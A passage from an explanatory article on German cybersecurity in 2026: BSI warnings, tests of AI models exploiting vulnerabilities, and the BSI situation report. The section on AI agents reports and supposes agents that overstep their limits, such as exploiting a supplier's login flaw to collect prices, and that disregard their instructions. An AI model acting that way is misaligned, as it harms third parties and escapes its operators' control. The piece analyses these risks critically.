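For exploitation, the results support Plattner's expectation of upheaval. They provide much less evidence about finding flaws, because the agents were told where to look. Some indirect evidence comes from the 69 cases in which Mythos obtained the secret value through a different vulnerability from the one it had been given, and the 90 in which GPT-5.5 did so. The agents often came across a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. However, Wang and colleagues note that the models may already have known about some flaws in older software, so Mozilla's experience is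 better evidence that models can find unknown ones.

In the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026), Holz said that private individuals cannot hack a bank with Mythos, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. He was more worried about organised criminals who build such models into automated attack systems. He considered well-protected critical infrastructure in no immediate danger, but saw a significantly higher risk for poorly maintained municipal IT, public utilities and service providers. Plattner had named much the same likely victims in November 2025.

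### How soon the abilities spread

Anthropic can refuse customers, but no company can control an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. How long Plattner's "soon" turns out to be therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models on 16 October 2026. The strongest open-weight model on their index of cybersecurity abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos, counting from April 2026, freely available models would match its abilities by about October or November 2026.

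Other estimates are similar. At the May briefing, Holz expected open models to catch up within six months to a year. In summer 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models could also repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

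Progress on Holz's benchmark suggests that they may. In May, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 exploited 4 of the 898 flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company reported in August that GLM-5.3 had exploited 105 of 869. This is close to GPT-5.5's result. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. That delay gives little time to organisations that need 11 days to install a single update.

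*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then tested GLM-5.3 in the race described above. The model used published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Open-weight models were useful for phishing even earlier. Rieck's group used models that already existed in spring 2026 to personalise phishing messages, which nearly tripled the rate at which people clicked on the links.

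### Linus Neumann's objection

Linus Neumann is a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's largest association of hackers. In an interview dated 24 June 2026 (Lüber, *Security means to reduce vulnerability*, 2026), he said that "the real problem isn’t an all-powerful enemy but our own vulnerability". He argued that most attackers are not particularly skilled and exploit widespread, well-known errors, and that solid IT work would solve most of the problems.

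Plattner had argued much the same in November 2025. She and Neumann both expect attackers to go where entry is easy, want organisations to invest in resilience, and agree that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit. But Neumann says attackers use the same method as before, only more polished, while Plattner spoke in April of a paradigm shift. He also rejects the government's plans for active cyber defence, which Dobrindt announced when he and Plattner presented the 2025 report. Neumann would rather spend the money on reducing vulnerabilities than on threatening criminals who have less to lose.

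His view fits most known attacks, but models like Mythos weaken one part of it. Good maintenance protects against flaws that have a patch, but it cannot close a zero-day vulnerability and comes too late if an exploit is ready within hours. Plattner's advice to shrink the attack surface is more useful here, because taking a system off the internet helps even if its flaws are unknown.

### The warning of August 2026

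On 3 August 2026 the German press reported warnings from the BSI and the domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (Knauth 2026, *Behörden warnen vor mehr KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen*). Both had told the newspaper Handelsblatt that they expected more capable AI models to make the threat worse. The intelligence service said that large-scale attacks were becoming easier, that the barriers to entry were falling, and that AI could help with reconnaissance, automation and scaling in any kind of cyber operation. Both authorities added that defenders needed AI as well.

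A BSI spokesperson, not Plattner, said the leading developers' models had shown "great potential" for finding vulnerabilities over the past year and could now exploit them too. In April 2024 the BSI had written that AI could not yet do this independently. It now saw cost as the main obstacle, because the strongest models need so much computing power that criminals have made limited use of them. The BSI expected cheaper hardware to lower that barrier.

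Some attacks may already cost little. Ament and colleagues paid $1,000 per Firefox exploit in October, which is at the low end of the range for most ransom payments. That range is $1,000 to $100,000, according to figures the German government cited in December 2025. Attackers have other costs, and many attempts fail. But they can use one exploit against many victims, so the cost per victim may be very small.

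## Autumn 2026: AI agents and a worse assessment of the threat

In an interview with Der Spiegel on 22 October 2026, Plattner said that AI developers gave far too little attention to the security of their systems and lacked the commitment and seriousness needed to prevent problems. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, her criticism applied to "all large providers, in the USA as in China". New security incidents caused by uncontrolled AI agents had kept coming to light, and she said nobody could be satisfied with that.

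Until then, Plattner had mostly spoken about people who use AI to attack. But an uncontrolled agent can do harm without any attacker. For example, a company might tell an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website, and the agent might exploit a flaw in the login page to get in. The supplier would then have suffered an intrusion that neither the company nor the AI provider wanted.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent

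Plattner held the providers responsible. It was their product, she said, and if they did not prevent such attacks, questions of liability could arise. Unternehmen-Heute mentions no specific liability rule. The choice of rule would matter a great deal, because a provider that runs a model on its own servers can monitor an agent and stop it, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

She considered the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* also reported. She thought the usual political instruments would not be enough either. She wanted technical rules that establish what kind of AI an agent is, who owns it, who commissioned it and what it may do. A body would then have to check that everyone follows the rules.

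A website operator today sees requests from an internet address, which reveal little about whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sent them. If every agent had to carry a verifiable identity, the operator could block agents without one and complain to the owners of those that misbehave. Limiting what an agent may do is harder. An agent that disregards its instructions may also disregard a list of prohibitions, so the system it runs on has to enforce the limits.

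Such rules would work best for agents whose owners obey the law, because a criminal has no reason to register one. Plattner seems to have been aware of this difference, since she spoke separately of problems caused by AI agents and of deliberate misuse by people. She did not expect either to subside quickly and said "restless times" lay ahead. Unternehmen-Heute's report includes no reply from a provider.

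### From "tense" to "tense to critical"

Four weeks later, on 19 November, the BSI presented its annual situation report for July 2025 to June 2026. It raised its rating from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing developments in AI and exploitation attacks, and said many organisations significantly overestimated their resilience. Plattner said the disruption caused above all by powerful AI agents had "set new standards", according to Knauth's *Alltagsgeräte im Visier* (2026). The report's figures end in June, months before her Spiegel interview.

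According to the BSI, agents based on large language models can now do much more than write phishing e-mails. They find vulnerabilities, develop the exploits at the same time, and combine several vulnerabilities into new methods of attack. Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits used to require different kinds of expertise, as the e-mail provider mailbox explains in *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026). The number of available specialists therefore limited the number of attacks. An agent can work on many targets around the clock and needs a person at only a few points.

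Flaws that seem minor on their own can become dangerous when an attacker combines them, which is called chaining. One flaw might let an outsider run a program on a company's web server, but with very few rights. A second might give that program more rights, and a third might let it reach the customer database. A company that rates each flaw separately may put off repairing the second and third because an outsider cannot use them directly. Finding a combination that works takes many failed attempts, and an agent can easily keep trying.

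The BSI said that chaining helps attackers spread inside a network as well as get into it. In 2024, Plattner's list of what AI could do in a ransomware attack did not include spreading inside a network, and the BSI had found no AI that could independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities. The BSI's assessment has therefore changed on both points. But none of the headline figures in the new report counts attacks by agents.

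Those figures mainly reflect a shift towards attacking systems that can be reached from the internet. Scans for vulnerable systems rose by 57 percent, while the number of new malware variants sent by e-mail fell by 20 percent. The fall is a little surprising, because the BSI had expected early on that AI would help more people produce malware. Attackers may have less use for e-mail attachments when they can break in directly. Phishing has not necessarily declined, since many phishing messages contain a link or a request instead of malware.

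### The 48 percent rise in attacks

The 48 percent rise in attacks given in the BSI's summary covers only exploitation attacks on the BSI's honeypots, according to Grams IT's *BSI-Lagebericht 2026* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the 166-page report. Honeypots are decoy computers that the BSI connects to the internet to record what attackers try. The BSI's score for attacks of all kinds rose by only 9 percent, and mailbox attributes almost all of that increase to exploitation attacks. The summary describes the 48 percent rise as an "increasing number of attacks, especially through exploitation attacks", and Knauth accordingly reported that attacks had risen by 48 percent.

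A honeypot is useful for observing trends because it records attacks that an ordinary company might never notice, but it cannot show how many companies attackers got into. Many of the attempts it records would fail against a well-maintained system, and one criminal with an automated tool can make a large number of them. The 57 percent rise in scans also comes from a honeypot, so the same limits apply.

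### The eight days to an exploit

Knauth's report begins with the warning that criminals need an average of only eight days to exploit a new vulnerability. That figure is for the second quarter of 2026. The average was 25 days for the whole reporting period and 53 for the previous one, according to Grams IT, mailbox and the trade magazine *manage it* in *Time-to-Exploit nur noch acht Tage*.

The BSI counts the days between a vulnerability becoming known and its first exploitation. Grams IT reports that this interval fell from 61 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 43, 32, 16 and finally 8 days. The last four values average just under 25, so the figure for the year is probably the mean of its four quarters.

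The definition doesn't specify which vulnerabilities the BSI included, and the choice can greatly change the result. For 2024, the consultancy cirosec reported an average of five days, less than a tenth of the BSI's figure for the third quarter of that year. Time to exploit can also be measured only for vulnerabilities that somebody exploits. The BSI counted 160 new vulnerabilities a day, or roughly 14,500 in a quarter, and attackers never use most of them. The eight-day figure therefore covers only the vulnerabilities that attackers choose, which are probably the easiest or most rewarding ones.

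Exploitation in the most recent quarter may also look faster than it was. Suppose three flaws become known on 1 June and attackers first use them after 2, 10 and 90 days. The average is 34 days, but a count that ends on 30 June includes only the first two and gives an average of 6 days. The BSI may have avoided this error, since it published the report more than four months after the period ended. The error would also not easily explain the earlier fall from 61 to 32 days, so the downward trend is more reliable than the eight-day figure.

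Attackers exploited one vulnerability from the reporting period, React2Shell, much faster than average. It affected a widely used web technology and had the highest possible severity rating. Grams IT reports that waves of attacks began within hours after somebody published a working demonstration on 4 December 2025. Attackers did not need AI for this because the demonstration already showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

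The BSI now advises organisations to install patches for serious vulnerabilities immediately on any system reachable from the internet. Those that patch late should also search the system for intruders, because a patch does not remove anyone who is already inside. Many companies install updates once a month, so a patch released at a random time waits about 15 days on average, nearly twice the eight days.

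The BSI expects most vulnerabilities exploited in the next reporting period to be zero-days, which would make faster patching less useful. A case in October 2026 came close to this. mailbox reported that researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws that had been in the programming language PHP for more than ten years. Technical details leaked before the official update on 21 October, and thousands of attempted attacks followed in the first hours after the update. Municipalities, hospitals, universities and others took web servers offline as a precaution. Unternehmen-Heute reported in a headline on 22 October that the BSI had so far found no attacks using the flaw. The researchers' use of AI does not show whether the attackers used it too.

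### What the BSI Cyber Index can show

The BSI Cyber Index sets 2024 at 100. It averaged 170 points in the reporting period, 50 percent more than in the period before, which implies an earlier average of about 113. According to Grams IT, the index was around 130 until the end of 2025, then rose to 181 in the first quarter of 2026 and 238 in the second.

The table shows the three scores that make up the index.

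| Score (2024 = 100) | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | about 101 | about 219 | +117% |
| Attacks | about 113 | 123 | +9% |
| Damage | about 126 | 168 | +33% |
| BSI Cyber Index | about 113 | 170 | +50% |

The values for the earlier period are calculated from the published percentages. The 219 for the attack surface assumes that the three scores count equally. This assumption is at least plausible, because it also gives an index of 113 for the earlier period, which matches the BSI's own percentage. On this calculation, the attack surface accounts for about 39 of the 57 points by which the index rose, damage for about 14 and attacks for about 3. Grams IT also concludes, without this calculation, that the main change is that more systems are open to attack, and that the number of attacks matters much less.

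The BSI says that attack surfaces grew mainly through the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet) and AI. According to mailbox, it cites a forecast of 617 million connected devices in Germany by the end of 2026, about a fifth more than a year earlier. AI here seems to include systems organisations install for their own use, which is separate from criminals' use of AI.

Failure to update software also adds to the attack surface. At the end of October 2025, 92 percent of the roughly 33,000 Exchange e-mail servers reachable from the internet were running outdated versions.

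The 35 percent rise in new vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. The BSI names it as one cause of the worsening index. But the number also rises when defenders search harder, as Mozilla did in April 2026, so it can go up even while software improves.

Part of the damage has little to do with AI either. The BSI reported an average of 75,400 infected systems in Germany to internet providers each day, 89 percent more than the year before. According to Knauth, 88 percent of them were Android devices, mostly consumer electronics such as cheap TV boxes. Some leave the factory with the malware installed. Criminals rent out the owners' internet connections to disguise their own attacks. Ransom payments per case also rose sharply, which the BSI says noticeably affected the index. Criminals may have demanded more because they chose richer victims, stole more damaging data or negotiated better, with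 or without AI.

The index does not yet include resilience, so it would not reflect improvements that have yet to affect its attack surface or damage scores, such as a newly practised emergency plan. But it can reflect some better defences. If companies took vulnerable servers off the internet, the attack surface score should fall, and if they restored their data from backups instead of paying a ransom, the damage score should fall too. Grams IT therefore goes too far in arguing that, without resilience, the index cannot reflect better defences and can only rise or stagnate.

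### The BSI's case for AI as the cause

The index does not measure AI use. A honeypot can record an exploit without revealing whether a person or a model wrote it, and the BSI drew on other knowledge to interpret the rise. Some coverage did not distinguish this interpretation from what the index measured. Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026) opened by stating as fact that the misuse of AI had made the danger much greater.

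The BSI bases its reasoning mainly on what AI models can do. They can find and exploit vulnerabilities very quickly, and exploitation is the part of the threat that grew. Attackers are scanning more, exploiting more and getting to a working exploit sooner, as one would expect if they were using such models. The independent tests by Thorsten Holz's team support the claim that the models have these abilities. Bitkom's *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026) offers some outside support for the claim that attackers use them. The association reported in August that AI was playing a growing role in cyberattacks, which cause three quarters of the more than 211 billion euros that German companies lose to data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage. However, a company that has been attacked often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

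The timing fits less well, because the index was already at 181 in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic presented Claude Mythos. The BSI itself said that criminals had made limited use of the strongest models, and freely available models were still poor at writing exploits in May.

If AI drove much of the rise up to June, it probably did so in less spectacular ways than the report's description of agents suggests. Criminals could have used ordinary models to understand a published vulnerability, adapt an existing exploit or sort the results of a scan. That would shorten the time to an exploit without an agent working alone. The BSI's warning about the coming year is therefore better supported than its explanation of the past one, because stronger models will be cheaper and easier to obtain.

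### The Greens' criticism of the government

The Green parliamentary group responded on the day the report appeared. In Grün Digital's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026), Jeanne Dillschneider, who is responsible for IT security in the group's work on the digital committee, and a colleague said the report confirmed their long-standing warnings. They called the government's record on IT security "pretty much a total failure" and listed what was missing:

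- the regulations needed to put the protection of critical infrastructure into practice
- a system for managing vulnerabilities, meaning rules for what authorities do with flaws they learn about
- a change to the constitution to strengthen the BSI, which the government had recently rejected
- reform of the "hacker paragraph", a criminal provision that the Greens believe holds back security research.

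The vulnerability rules matter more if the BSI is right about zero-days. An authority that keeps a flaw secret for its own investigations leaves everyone else exposed to it, and AI makes it more likely that a criminal will find the same flaw.

The Greens also objected to the new powers for active cyber defence that the Bundestag had approved that month. They said the government was creating chaos by handing out powers indiscriminately, when it should be protecting systems and advising smaller companies. Linus Neumann had made a similar argument in June. As an opposition party, the Greens have an interest in describing the situation as a government failure. They mentioned AI only alongside the trade in criminal services and attacks by states. They did not blame Plattner, and thanked her and the BSI's staff for their work.

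### Plattner's complaint about basic protection

In early December, Plattner said that German companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure were inadequately prepared for AI-driven attacks. "There are considerable deficits even in basic protection," she told Handelsblatt for its 4 December edition. The news agency dts distributed her remarks the evening before, and Unternehmen-Heute published the dts report as *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen*.

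Plattner said that large listed companies generally knew what they were doing, while smaller ones often lacked staff and knowledge, and some did not know how much danger they were in. Many organisations had not divided their networks into separate areas or installed available updates, and they often managed passwords and login details badly. The situation report's figures support her on smaller companies. According to *manage it*, these companies meet an average of 55 percent of the minimum requirements, compared with about 56 percent a year earlier.

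Her complaint repeats much of what she said about exposed systems in November 2025. Of the measures she named, dividing the network is especially useful against the zero-day attacks the BSI now expects, because an intruder on the web server then has to get through another barrier to reach the payroll or the backups. An agent that chains vulnerabilities may get through that barrier too, but each extra step gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

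Plattner also pointed to the stricter security requirements that have applied since December 2025. She said the BSI wanted to help companies first but would have to act if they failed to respond after several attempts. It was already monitoring operators of critical infrastructure and had opened proceedings that could lead to fines.
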